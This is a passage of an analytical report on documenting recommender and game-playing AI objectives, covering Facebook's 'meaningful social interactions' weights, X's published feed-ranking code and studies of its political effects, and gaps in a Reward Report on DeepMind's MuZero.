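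The researcher inferred that some publishers would exploit the measured correlation between angry comments and clicks. Other staff concluded that the heavy weight on reshares was amplifying angry voices. An upsetting story might attract both clicks and angry comments under any ranking, so the correlation alone does not show what the new weights added. Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president, replied that people will exploit any optimisation to some extent, and that the company had an integrity team to find and limit such problems.

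Political parties gave similar accounts to Facebook researchers, who wrote them up in April 2019. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and the researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

This is direct testimony about why people changed what they posted, which traffic data cannot provide. But the Polish figure is a party's own estimate, and a party that campaigns negatively has reason to blame the platform. Outside measurements don't establish the cause either. One firm found that insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics rose by 43% over 15 months, but the period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, before the change. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted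 Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study that found engagement with local Republican groups rose sharply after the change, even though Democratic groups posted more. Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions and pointed to research showing that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades, but this doesn't rule out that the change made political posts more negative.

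The parties' response is exogenous feedback, because the formula took the supply of posts as given. A Facebook spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was not a "sea change", because the ranking had already used likes, comments and shares, and that the company had run three tests on a subset of users before launch. But such tests, like holdout groups, reveal little about how publishers will adapt.

### Changes to the weights

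| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 2017 | Every reaction emoji counts as five likes |
| 2018 | Every reaction emoji falls to four likes |
| Spring 2020 | Expected comments and shares further down a chain of reshares count for less on civic and health posts |
| 2020 | Every reaction emoji falls to 1.5 likes; reshares also fall to 1.5 |
| September–October 2020 | "Angry" falls to zero; "love" and "sad" rise to two; single-character comments stop counting |
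| January 2021 | The maximum weight for live video falls from 600 to 60 after the Capitol riot |

Most of the dates for reactions come from Merrill and Oremus (2021), *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*. They report that the weight for anger became zero in September 2020, but a staff post dated 15 September, which Metz cites, gives the planned date as around 1 October.

A screenshot described by Nieman Lab (2021) shows that an employee asked early on whether the fivefold weight would favour controversial posts. In 2019, data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation, "toxic" political posts and low-quality news. From July, staff proposed cutting the weight of several reactions. Managers dropped the worldwide version at the last minute because, one employee later wrote, they were wary of treating some emotions differently from others. Facebook had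 already begun demoting posts with disproportionately angry reactions in April 2019, but the documents don't show where it applied this demotion or what effect it had.

Demotion also failed for the highest-scoring posts. It typically halved a post's score, which was enough to lower an average post with a few hundred points. But scores had no upper limit, and a few posts reached a billion, so they stayed at the top of the feed even after their scores were halved. An accurate description of the demotion rule could therefore have misled readers about its effect.

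In April 2019, a data scientist proposed limiting reshared posts that reach people who neither know nor follow the original poster. Early tests of a related change reduced the spread of false content about politics and health, and Facebook adopted it for those subjects. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, proposed extending the change in 2020. Zuckerberg was open to a test but, by her account, would not launch the extension if it had a "material tradeoff with MSI impact", so the proposal was judged partly by the metric that staff were criticising. In 2021, Facebook began giving less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Backstrom said that for sensitive subjects, the drawbacks of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits.

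After Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, but were as active on Facebook as before. This is stronger evidence than the earlier correlations because Facebook had changed the ranking. However, the company adjusted several other signals in the same release, and Merrill and Oremus do not explain how the data scientists separated the effects of these changes. Facebook spokeswoman Dani Lever replied that the company was still working to understand which content creates negative experiences, including posts with a disproportionate number of angry reactions.

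Angry reactions were also a small part of the total. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that coverage of the leak focused on anger, although the fivefold weight applied to all the new reactions. In 2020, people clicked "angry" 429 million times a week and "love" 11 billion times a week, so with equal weights, "love" would have received about 25 times as many points.

In the example, suppose all the reactions to the article are angry, all those to the photo are "love", and comments keep their 30 points. Under the late 2020 weights, the article scores 1.24 and the photo 0.58, so the article still comes first. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay argues that the 2020 changes may have backfired, because comments kept a high weight while reshares lost theirs, which increased the relative advantage of posts that start arguments. It is not publicly known whether Facebook later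 reduced the weight of comments.

The reasons for a weight were not always technical. According to a July 2020 document, staff asked the communications department whether a weight of zero or 0.5 for the "angry" reaction would be "more externally defendable".

### What reached the public, and how

In 2017, Facebook told the news site Mashable that reactions counted "a little more than likes", although they counted five times as much as likes. Zuckerberg suggested in a public comment that users could press "angry" to show that they disliked something, but doing so made Facebook more likely to show them similar posts.

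Haugen's lawyers told the SEC that Zuckerberg had misled investors in 2018 by announcing that Facebook would emphasise meaningful interactions over engagement, according to Gizmodo Australia. Lever said the metric was meant to improve people's experience by favouring posts that start conversations between family and friends. Both descriptions of the goal appear in the internal documents, including a training video in which an employee gave ethical and business reasons for the change.

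The *Wall Street Journal* first reported on the documents in September 2021. Redacted copies then reached a consortium of 17 news organisations, and in 2022 the technology site Gizmodo began releasing the documents themselves. *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, introduces the ranking batch, which includes three parts of a series explaining the MSI metric. Gizmodo withheld the other two parts as sensitive. The batch also contains an employee's lament for a discontinued internal tool that helped staff understand why a post ranked where it did.

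Most of the leaked documents are posts and comment threads from Facebook's internal network, as a former integrity employee pointed out to Newton in *The Facebook Papers' missing piece*. They are good evidence of what staff knew and argued about, but weaker evidence of what the company decided, because an employee could post a proposal that nobody adopted.

### Meta's later descriptions and the court cases

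Meta's publications have described the ranking without giving its weights. In April 2018, Mosseri restated the January announcement and added a video. The 2021 announcement about political posts listed the signals that would count for less, but not the size of the reductions. In 2023, Meta began publishing "system cards", which list the kinds of signals and predictions each of its recommenders uses without their weights, so a reader could learn that Facebook predicts comments, but not whether a comment counts as much as one like or thirty. X has published ranking code, and European law now requires large platforms to report on the risks of their recommenders.

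Despite Facebook's secrecy about the ranking, the parties in Poland and Spain had worked out what it favoured within about a year by watching their own results. Ordinary users had no comparable way to learn what their reactions did. Facebook has often defended the secrecy by arguing that the details would show bad actors how to exploit the ranking.

Lawsuits have since become another source of internal documents, including two California cases about children's use of social media (The Markup, *‘We’re basically pushers’*, 2026). In Tennessee, Instagram's top data scientist testified that the company aims to increase the number of "sessions" by teenagers, not their total time in the app, though he admitted that their time had been rising (Law360, *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told*). Ten three-minute visits by a teenager contribute more to that goal than two twenty-minute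 visits, even though they total ten minutes less.

The testimony comes from a company defending itself, but it fits the older documents. In early 2019, Facebook's ranking team concluded that optimising MSI was no longer an effective way of "growing sessions". The team was therefore judging MSI, Facebook's announced goal, by how well it served another goal, increasing the number of sessions.

Several states' case against Meta over young users went to trial in Oakland in August 2026 (TechSpot, *Meta goes to trial over Facebook and Instagram's impact on young users*, 2026). That month Mosseri, by then head of Instagram, was asked in testimony about evidence that employees had limited his exposure to data on teenagers' safety, and he said this was news to him (Bell, *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'*, 2026). If the evidence is right, a company can hold a measurement that the person responsible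 for the product does not see.

### Explaining exposure to the people who post

Peretti had to infer the effect of the 2018 weights from BuzzFeed's numbers and by watching other publishers. In *Why didn't more people see it?*, Varasteh and Burke (2026) propose giving such providers an explanation of their items' exposure. They trained three recommenders on film ratings from MovieLens and listening data from Last.fm, and measured each item's exposure as the share of users whose top ten recommendations included it. A separate model then predicted that exposure from a few features, such as the item's popularity and how often it appeared in the histories of similar users. It accounted for 83% to 93% of the variation in exposure between items.

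Part of this accuracy comes from how Varasteh and Burke defined the features. Four features describe only the users who were recommended the item and are set to zero if nobody was, so their values already show which items had no exposure. Varasteh and Burke defend this choice by saying that they want to describe exposure after the fact. They also note that popularity, which doesn't have this problem, was the strongest feature for one recommender on both datasets.

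They did not test the explanations on real providers, who could have acted on few of them. A musician can change how energetic a song is, but that had almost no influence on exposure, and a musician can't control popularity or the histories of similar users. Publishers on Facebook, however, could act on the factor that mattered most by writing posts that provoked comments. Honest publishers could have learned from an accurate explanation why they were losing readers, but others could have used it to gain readers.

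## X's published ranking code

X, which was called Twitter when Elon Musk bought it in 2022, is the only large social network to publish parts of its ranking code, so outsiders can read some of what publishers on Facebook had to guess. The code orders the "For You" feed, which users see by default and which mixes posts from accounts they follow with posts from accounts they don't follow. X has released versions of the code on GitHub that differ in what they leave out.

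| Release | Values of the weights | Trained ranking model |
|---|---|---|
| March–April 2023 | In a separate document | No |
| 20 January 2026 | No | No |
| 15 May 2026 | No | A small version |
| 13 August 2026 | Yes | A small version |

None of the releases includes the records of users' behaviour on which X trains its models.

### The 2023 weights

Twitter's formula, like Facebook's, was a weighted sum of predicted actions. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply, and 75 for a reply that the post's author then answered. The software vendor PostEverywhere lists the negative weights from the same documentation as −74 for negative feedback, such as blocking the author, and −369 for a report.

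These numbers came from a README, an explanatory file, in a second repository. The ranking program itself set every weight to zero by default, so readers had to trust that Twitter used the README's numbers. Early readers also disagreed about the values. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, cites a data scientist's reading that a reply was worth 27 retweets. With the README's reply weight of 13.5, a reply is worth 27 likes or 13.5 retweets. Either Twitter changed the value or the data scientist confused likes with retweets.

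The code did expose one hand-written rule of public interest, which multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four. Twitter's subscription page advertised a boost only for their replies. But the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* warns that doubling a post's score does not necessarily double its readership. The higher score might move a post from fortieth place to tenth for one user and leave its place unchanged for another, and the responses of the first few readers affect how many more people see it. Only Twitter could measure the total effect, by running experiments.

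Musk promised to keep the 2023 code up to date, but X never did, according to Social Media Today.

### How the 2026 system builds a feed

On 10 January 2026, a month after the European Union fined X for breaking transparency rules, Musk promised to publish a new version of the code within seven days. It appeared on 20 January, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). X's README for the May update (2026) describes the steps.

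When a user opens the feed, the system looks up their recent likes, replies and other actions, along with the accounts they follow. It then collects candidate posts from two main sources, Thunder and Phoenix. Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and supplies those from followed accounts. Phoenix searches for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. It uses one neural network to turn the user's history into a list of numbers and a second to do the same for each post, then picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts they have blocked or muted.

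The remaining candidates go to a transformer, the type of neural network behind most chatbots. X adapted this one from Grok-1, a language model made by xAI. It uses the user's history to estimate the probability that they will take each of 15 actions on a post, from liking it to reporting it. The network processes each candidate separately, so a post's predictions don't depend on which other posts are in the batch. The system then combines the predictions in the same kind of weighted sum as in 2023, again with negative weights for blocks, mutes and reports, but the README doesn't give the values of the weights.

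The system then lowers the scores of repeated posts by one author and of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, sorts the list, and removes spam and violent material. The sizes of these adjustments became public only in August. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a detailed reading of the August code, reports that an author's second post keeps 62.5% of its score, the third 43.75%, and later ones at least 25%. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75%, as do replies and reposts from followed accounts. The system can also raise one new post from a small account to about fifteenth place, and it spreads out posts that resemble each other.

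Suppose a followed account has two posts that score 0.20 and 0.18, and a stranger's post scores 0.16. The adjustments leave the first post at 0.20 but lower the second to 0.113 and the stranger's to 0.12, so the stranger's post now ranks above the second. A reader of the May code would have known that both adjustments existed, but not which of these two posts would rank higher.

### Why the formula does not fix the order

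The missing weights matter even more, because they help determine whether a user sees a recipe they would probably like or a complaint about cyclists they might answer or report.

| | Recipe | Complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 20% | 5% |
| Chance of a reply | 1% | 3% |
| Chance of a report | 0 | 0.03% |
| Score with the 2023 weights | 0.235 | 0.319 |
| Score with the August 2026 weights | 0.150 | 0.105 |

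Both sets of weights fit the formula that X published in January and May, but they rank the posts in opposite orders. Even if nobody reported the complaint, its rank would depend on whether a reply counts for more than 7.5 likes. A reply counted for 27 likes in 2023 and 10 in August 2026.

Social Media Today lists the main August values. Copying a post's link is worth 20 points. A reply, quote or direct message is worth 5, a follow 4, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. A report is worth −234, a mute about −59, a tap on "not interested" about −43 and a block about −31.

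People soon divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that this is wrong because the weights multiply the probability that a particular viewer will act, not the number of people who have acted. In the example, the 0.03% chance of a report lowers the complaint's score by 0.07, as much as a 14-percentage-point drop in the chance of a like would. Reports are so rare that a small weight on them would barely affect the order of posts.

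### A release every four weeks

Musk also promised to repeat the January release every four weeks, with "comprehensive developer notes" on what had changed. The first update was due on 17 February but came on 15 May, more than 16 weeks after the January release. The second followed almost 13 weeks later, on 13 August, by which time X should have published seven.

The notes for the May update list seven additions, including Grox, a service that classifies posts, and the code that places advertisements. Bessi, who writes a newsletter on machine learning, says the update turned a dump of code into a system that people could run. But the notes mostly name components that X had added to the public code, so readers could not tell which of them had also changed the live feed. In July, when the public code was two months old, X began to give priority to replies from people a user follows, according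 to *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (Moon, 2026).

Since the autumn, X has published faster than it promised. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread from early December by someone who reads each release with the help of the AI model Claude, describes changes on 19 and 24 November and then a release with 211 files and 15,000 new lines. Mick also tracks the weight for "not interested":

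| August | Late September | Mid-October | Early November | Early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −43.2 | −47.52 | −52.272 | −53.07 | −55.72 |

The first two steps are increases of exactly 10% and the last is 5%, so X's engineers are probably adjusting the number by hand and watching the result. Mick gives no reason from X for any of the steps. An outsider compiled this history, which belongs in a changelog.

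Weights are also easy to misread in isolation. Mick calculates that a "not interested" now weighs as much as 78.7 likes, up from 75 a week earlier. But the ratio was 86.4 in August, and the weight of a like has since risen from 0.5 to 0.708. Over the four months, the penalty therefore shrank relative to a like but grew by 29% relative to a copied link, which still adds 20 points.

### What the August release leaves out

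Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, calls the August release far more substantial than the earlier ones. That release added the working weights and the code that filters posts. According to an anonymous list, *What's missing* (2026), X withheld the trained parameters of the live Phoenix model, the instructions it gives Grox, the advertising auction and the code that assembles a user's history, and it replaced several cut-offs with the placeholder 9.99. X says it excluded material because full details would help people game the system, and Onyx Digital's *Excluded to reduce gameability* takes its title from that reason.

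The model X packaged in May has two transformer layers and comes in an archive of about 3 gigabytes. According to Hello AI's *X just open sourced its algorithm*, the live model is larger. Anyone can run the smaller model on their own computer and get a ranking, but it may not match what X's users saw.

X now labels posts that fish for replies. According to X's description of the label, predicted replies no longer count towards such a post's score. Mick found the labels and the code that looks them up, but the setting that turns the rule on in the ranking is not public, so the rule can't be confirmed. Mick guesses that it is on. This matters because a reply has a weight of 20 instead of 5 on an original post when the author and the user follow each other. The public code also contains features that X has built but left off, such as a 70% cut for strangers' posts that get unusually many reposts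 or link clicks.

Outsiders cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes. In July, Musk promised to open all of X's code after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to check that the live system matches it, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). The August release was 10 to 15 times larger than the previous one but still incomplete. Commenters on Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* objected that nobody outside the company can verify it. As a partial check, X lets people who have posted at least ten times in a month download a file showing any labels it has applied to their account or posts. They can compare those labels with the published rules, but not with any post's score.

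### When a trained model replaces written rules

X says in its README that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from the system. The 2023 version used hundreds of hand-engineered features. The new model learns from users' past engagement which posts are relevant to them, and X argues that this makes its data processing much simpler.

It also removes much of what a reader could inspect. In 2023, anyone could find the line that multiplied subscribers' scores. If Phoenix has learned that a certain user is easily drawn into arguments about immigration, that knowledge is spread across the model's parameters and doesn't appear in any line of code. Onyx Digital concludes that the code reveals the architecture but not the outcome. Even a complete history of the repository would not record behaviour feedback unless X also published when it retrained the model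 and on what data.

X's claim about heuristics is easy to overstate, because the August code contains many hand-written rules, including the 75% factor for strangers and the penalties for prolific authors. The transformer only predicts what users will do, and people at X still decide how much each prediction counts.

Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) quotes Musk's case for openness, which is that the algorithm is "dumb" but the public can watch X improve it, and that no other social media company allows this. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, hopes that outsiders will submit improvements. Musk's comparison with other companies is fair, since Meta's system cards contain no weights. But outsiders cannot test the ranking rules they propose on the live model or on users.

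The researchers Engadget interviewed thought the January code was of little use for understanding how X works. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist, judged it less transparent than the 2023 code because the weights and training data were missing. The August release added the weights.

### What the feed does to political views

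In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) measured the feed's effects without X's cooperation. In the summer of 2023, users could choose between the For You feed and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. The researchers recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov, assigned each at random to one of the feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. At the end, 4,965 people answered a second survey. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the experiment tested both turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

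| Change in percentage points | Turning it on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Use X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Share Republicans' policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Find the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Hold anti-Zelensky views | +7.4 | −0.8 |

All the effects of turning the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of turning it off were. On an index of all the policy and news questions, turning it on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, about the distance from the 50th to the 55th percentile. That shift is small for one person but noticeable across a country. Party loyalty and hostility to the other party did not change. The effect seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents.

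The researchers also collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see on each feed. Conservative posts were about 20% more common on the algorithmic feed than on the chronological one, and posts by news organisations were 58% less common. People who switched the algorithm on started following more conservative activists. As a result, even their chronological feeds would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched it on.

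Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026), a press summary, states that the effects persist after users return to a chronological feed. The study did not test this directly, because Gauthier and colleagues never turned the algorithm on for anyone and then off again. They infer persistence from changes in which accounts users followed, and from people who already used the algorithm, whose views did not change when they lost it. These existing users were three times as numerous as those who started on the chronological feed, so a small sample is unlikely to explain the absence of an effect. But the researchers acknowledge that people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from the others in ways the survey did not measure.

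None of the 2023 weights concerned politics, so a reader of the code could not have predicted which way opinions would move. The experiment measured the shift but couldn't isolate which part of the ranking caused it, and X could have altered the ranking during those seven weeks without the researchers knowing. X has since replaced that system, so the result may not apply to the feed of 2026.

### When replies are objections

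In a second study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) found that the ranking amplified posts at odds with the stated values of the 715 American users they studied. In an article on Stuff, the researchers attribute this to replies. People reply rarely, and often to posts that clash with their values, but the system gives those replies much more weight than their many likes.

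Under the August weights, a 2% chance of a reply adds as much to a post's score as a 20% chance of a like. Anyone can now read that ratio in the code, but the code doesn't show whether the replies express interest or disgust. The researchers had to measure people's values to find that out. X's new labels may not help much here, since a post can provoke objections without asking for replies.

The posts that the feed amplified were more than four times as misaligned for Democrats as for Republicans. The researchers attribute this to Democrats objecting more often to the posts they reply to, though 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) says the exact reason is unclear. If the researchers are right, X could apply the same weights to everyone and still give the two groups very different feeds.

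## MuZero in board games and Atari

The objective of a game-playing program should be much easier to document than that of a social network's ranking. The rules of a board game already define winning, while people have to decide what the ranking should reward. Gilbert and colleagues wrote a Reward Report for DeepMind's MuZero that also covers its predecessors AlphaGo and AlphaZero.

AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, had learned partly from human games. AlphaZero learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi entirely by self-play, but its engineers programmed in the rules so that it could look ahead. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which has to learn for itself what its moves lead to. MuZero matched AlphaZero in all three board games and set a new record for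 average performance on 57 Atari video games.

### How MuZero chooses a move

MuZero has three neural networks. The representation network $h$ converts recent observations $o$, such as the last eight positions on a Go board, into a set of numbers called the hidden state $s$. The dynamics network $g$ takes a hidden state and a possible move $a$ and predicts the immediate reward $r$ and the next hidden state. The prediction network $f$ takes a hidden state and produces a policy $p$, which gives each move a probability, and a value $v$, which estimates the rewards still to come.

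$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

MuZero's hidden states only have to lead to accurate predictions. Training doesn't require them to resemble a Go board, so engineers can't read MuZero's plans as a series of positions.

MuZero plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations one simulation at a time. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly follows the move with the highest value of

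$$Q(a) + c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}$$

Here $Q(a)$ is the average value that earlier simulations found after move $a$, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $P(a)$ is the policy's probability for that move. $N(a)$ is the number of simulations that have tried the move, $N$ is the total for all moves in that position, and $c$ is about 1.25. The second term is a bonus for moves to which the policy gives a high probability but that the search has rarely tried. When a simulation reaches a new position, the networks evaluate it and the result is used to update the averages along the path. MuZero runs 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari.

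### Training on its own games

During training, MuZero replays stretches of past games and predicts five moves ahead from a chosen position. The loss adds up three errors at each step:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{5}\left[\ell^p(\pi_{t+k},p^k)+\ell^v(z_{t+k},v^k)+\ell^r(u_{t+k},r^k)\right]$$

The policy error compares the network's move probabilities with $\pi$, the share of the search's simulations that went to each move. The policy learns to predict the search's output without searching, which improves the next search. The value error compares the predicted value with $z$, which in board games is the final result. The reward error compares the predicted reward with the actual reward $u$. MuZero omits this error in board games because nothing is scored before the end. A further term penalises large parameters.

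For each board game, DeepMind used 1,000 of Google's specialised chips to play games and 16 to train the network on those games. The latest version of the network always played, and DeepMind replaced it every 1,000 training steps, so about 1,000 versions played in turn over a million steps. The training examples came from the most recent million games.

This is behaviour feedback, since the moves each version prefers determine what the next one learns about. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes the effect on openings. AlphaZero starts by giving every first move the same probability and narrows its choice as training proceeds. It then plays few games with the openings it has abandoned, just as a film on page forty of a recommender's list collects few ratings.

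Self-play has two advantages over the film site. The program adds some randomness to its moves during training, so it occasionally retries moves it had stopped playing. The rules also determine the result of every game, so the program gets reliable evidence about any position it reaches.

### Winning games and scoring points

In board games, MuZero's reward is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and the discount factor is 1. Neither the margin of victory nor the length of the game matters, so a half-point win at Go after 300 moves is worth as much as a large win after 100.

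In Atari, the reward is the points that each action scores, and the discount factor is 0.997. MuZero makes a decision every four frames, or 15 times a second, so a reward loses half its weight in about 15 seconds. Points a minute away keep about 7% of their weight, although a game can last half an hour. Scoring 1,000 points now therefore counts for more than scoring 10,000 a minute later.

Atari scores also vary enormously, from 21 in Pong to nearly a million in Asterix. To train on both, the networks predict a compressed version of each total $x$:

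$$\text{sign}(x)\left(\sqrt{|x|+1}-1+0.001x\right)$$

In Atari games, MuZero's scaling turns 100 points into about 9 and 10,000 points into about 109. The program converts its predictions back into points before the search uses them, so Schrittwieser and colleagues describe the scaling as invisible to the rest of the algorithm.

Compressing the values can change which action looks best when the outcome is uncertain. If an action is equally likely to lead to 0 or 10,000 points, and the network can't tell which, the average is 5,000 points. But the network learns the average of the compressed values, 54.5, which converts back to only about 2,780 points. MuZero would then prefer an action that leads to a certain 3,000. A record that gave the Atari objective as "the game score" would leave out both this preference for certain outcomes and the short horizon.

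### The reward and the rating

The Reward Report describes MuZero's reward as "entirely prescribed as win rate, and the resulting Elo rating". Elo is a scale for comparing players, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about 76% of their games. The description is roughly right for board games if "win rate" means the result of each game, but Elo is not part of the reward.

The win rate also can't measure progress in self-play. When one network plays both sides, every win is also a loss, so the average reward is zero however well the network plays. DeepMind therefore ran a separate tournament in which versions from different stages of training played one another and an established program: Stockfish in chess, Elmo in shogi and AlphaZero in Go. It calculated Elo ratings from the results, using the established programs' published ratings as fixed points. Different fixed points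 would have changed all the ratings, even with the same game results.

The Atari results are reported on a similar evaluation scale, where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%. Human scores have no role in MuZero's training here either. MuZero's median across the 57 games was 2,041%, but it scored no points in Montezuma's Revenge and did worse than random play in Skiing.

The report also describes self-play as agents measuring themselves against "past training snapshots". In the MuZero paper, old versions appear as opponents only in the rating tournament. The latest version generates the training games, and games from older versions are used only while they remain among the last million. The report covers three generations of programs, so its description may refer to an earlier one. This matters because a program that plays only against its latest version may lose the ability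 to counter styles it no longer uses, which it would keep facing if it trained against old versions.

### What the report leaves blank

Several entries in the Reward Report are empty or marked as undocumented. Much of the missing information was in the appendices of the MuZero paper, which DeepMind had published more than two years earlier.

| Entry | Reward Report | MuZero paper |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Full details and code not released | Pseudocode and the main settings |
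| Data flow | "Not well documented" | Source of the games, size of the store, method of sampling |
| Engineering tricks | "Not documented" | Rescaling of losses, gradients and hidden states |
| Limitations | Blank | Longer searches help little in Atari; no chance events in the learned model; no games with hidden information, such as poker |
| Validity of evaluation | Blank | Ten training runs on each of five Atari games; two sets of starting positions |
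| Changelog | "N/A" | A list of differences from AlphaZero |

A smaller set of gaps is due to secrecy. DeepMind's supplementary files contain pseudocode and the data behind the charts, but not the trained networks, the code used in the experiments or records of the games. With access to the final Go network and the code, outsiders could look for positions the network misjudges and check whether the pseudocode leaves out anything important.

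An investigator trying to find out why MuZero misjudges a position would want to know whether similar positions came up in self-play. Publishing the final network would not reveal this, because the positions depended on how roughly 1,000 successive versions of the network played. The training program kept only the last million games in memory, so even DeepMind's engineers can't look up earlier games unless the company saved them elsewhere.

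Repeating the training wouldn't recover the original self-play games. Games entered the training data as soon as they finished, so small differences in timing would probably lead to different networks and then to different games. If DeepMind had kept the intermediate versions of the network, it could at least generate new games in the style of each.

Gilbert and colleagues wrote one report about three programs, which is a simpler explanation for the missing changelog. They say in the introduction that they will document the program's development through successive stages, and other entries do cover that history, but the report lists no dated changes to the reward, the data or the search. The maintenance section is also inconsistent. In one entry they expect no updates, but in the next they promise a revision whenever DeepMind releases a new game-playing program. The changelog was still "N/A"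 in 2023, after DeepMind had adapted MuZero for YouTube's video compression.

### Is the simulator reality?

The Reward Report justifies its brief account of testing with the claim that "for games, the simulator is reality". This is true of the rules, which are the same on a simulated Go board as on the one Lee Sedol used in Seoul. The invented traffic controller, by contrast, had problems because its simulated road was too short.

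MuZero plans with a learned model instead of the real rules, and that model may be wrong. In Go, MuZero still played as well as AlphaZero did with the real rules, even when given up to ten seconds per move, about 100 times as long as in training. In Atari, performance stopped improving at about 100 simulations per move, and Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that errors in the model may be the reason.

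The Atari simulator is deterministic, so a program could in principle do well by repeating a memorised sequence of actions. To guard against this, DeepMind began some test games with up to 30 idle steps and others from positions that human experts had reached. Most of MuZero's scores were only modestly lower from the human positions, but its Boxing score fell from 100 to 57 and its Q*bert score from about 72,000 to 39,000.

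In a two-player game, the real environment also includes the opponent. In self-play, MuZero played only against versions of itself, and the rules don't determine how anyone else will play.

The report lists one failure, AlphaGo's loss to Lee Sedol in the fourth of their five games. AlphaGo had given too little weight to Lee's 78th move. Expert players judged its replies between moves 79 and 87 to be poor, and by the report's count it resigned at move 178, when it estimated its chance of winning at below 20%.

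Gilbert and colleagues explain that AlphaGo's search discarded lines that looked irrelevant, and that move 78 was far from anything in the games it had learned from. Under MuZero's search formula, a program can overlook a move even though no rule excludes it. If the policy gives one reply a probability of 20% and another 0.01%, the bonus for trying the first is initially 2,000 times as large. Even after 800 simulations, the bonus for the unlikely reply is below 0.004, so the search may never try it. In self-play, the policy learns an opponent's likely replies from the program's own play.

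But this can explain only why the move was unexpected. Once Lee had played it, AlphaGo no longer had to predict it, yet it still replied badly for several moves. It must also have misjudged the positions that followed, or failed to search them deeply enough. DeepMind's search logs might help distinguish between these explanations, but the report relies on press accounts of the game.

AlphaGo's loss is also imperfect evidence about MuZero. AlphaGo had studied human games, so its blind spot didn't come from self-play alone, and in the MuZero paper, the program played board games only against other programs. Researchers have since found more systematic weaknesses in KataGo, an open-source Go program that also trains by self-play.

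### How professional Go changed

The Reward Report treats changes in human play as an oversight metric and counts more creative or less predictable play as a benefit. Its evidence is Fan Hui's account of his improved ranking and a remark by the former chess champion Garry Kasparov about AlphaZero's attacking style. Other researchers have since used records of professional Go games to measure this exogenous feedback.

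In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined 5.8 million Go moves from 1950 to 2021. They used KataGo to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning, compared with KataGo's own choice. Move quality changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. Afterwards, ordinary moves improved by about 0.6 percentage points, which would add up to about 18 percentage points over a player's first 30 moves against an opponent who had not improved.

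The researchers also identified the first move in each game that departed from every earlier game in the database. These novel moves improved by 1.1 points. They had been 0.6 points worse than other moves before 2016 and were 0.1 points worse afterwards. Players also began to depart from known sequences earlier in the game.

The improvement seems to have depended less on AlphaGo's matches than on programs that players could use at home. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) compares professional play before and after the public release of Leela, a free program, in 2017. Across 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals, the average gap between the move played and the program's best move fell by 0.76 percentage points from 2.47, or about 30%. Younger players improved more, perhaps because they were quicker to study with the software.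 *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) likewise suggests that seeing a program's moves helped professionals little, and that seeing its reasoning helped them more.

DeepMind did not release MuZero for players to study with, so it probably had little direct effect on them. The report's oversight metric therefore reflects a family of programs, most of which DeepMind did not build. It would be hard to assign a share of the change to any one program.

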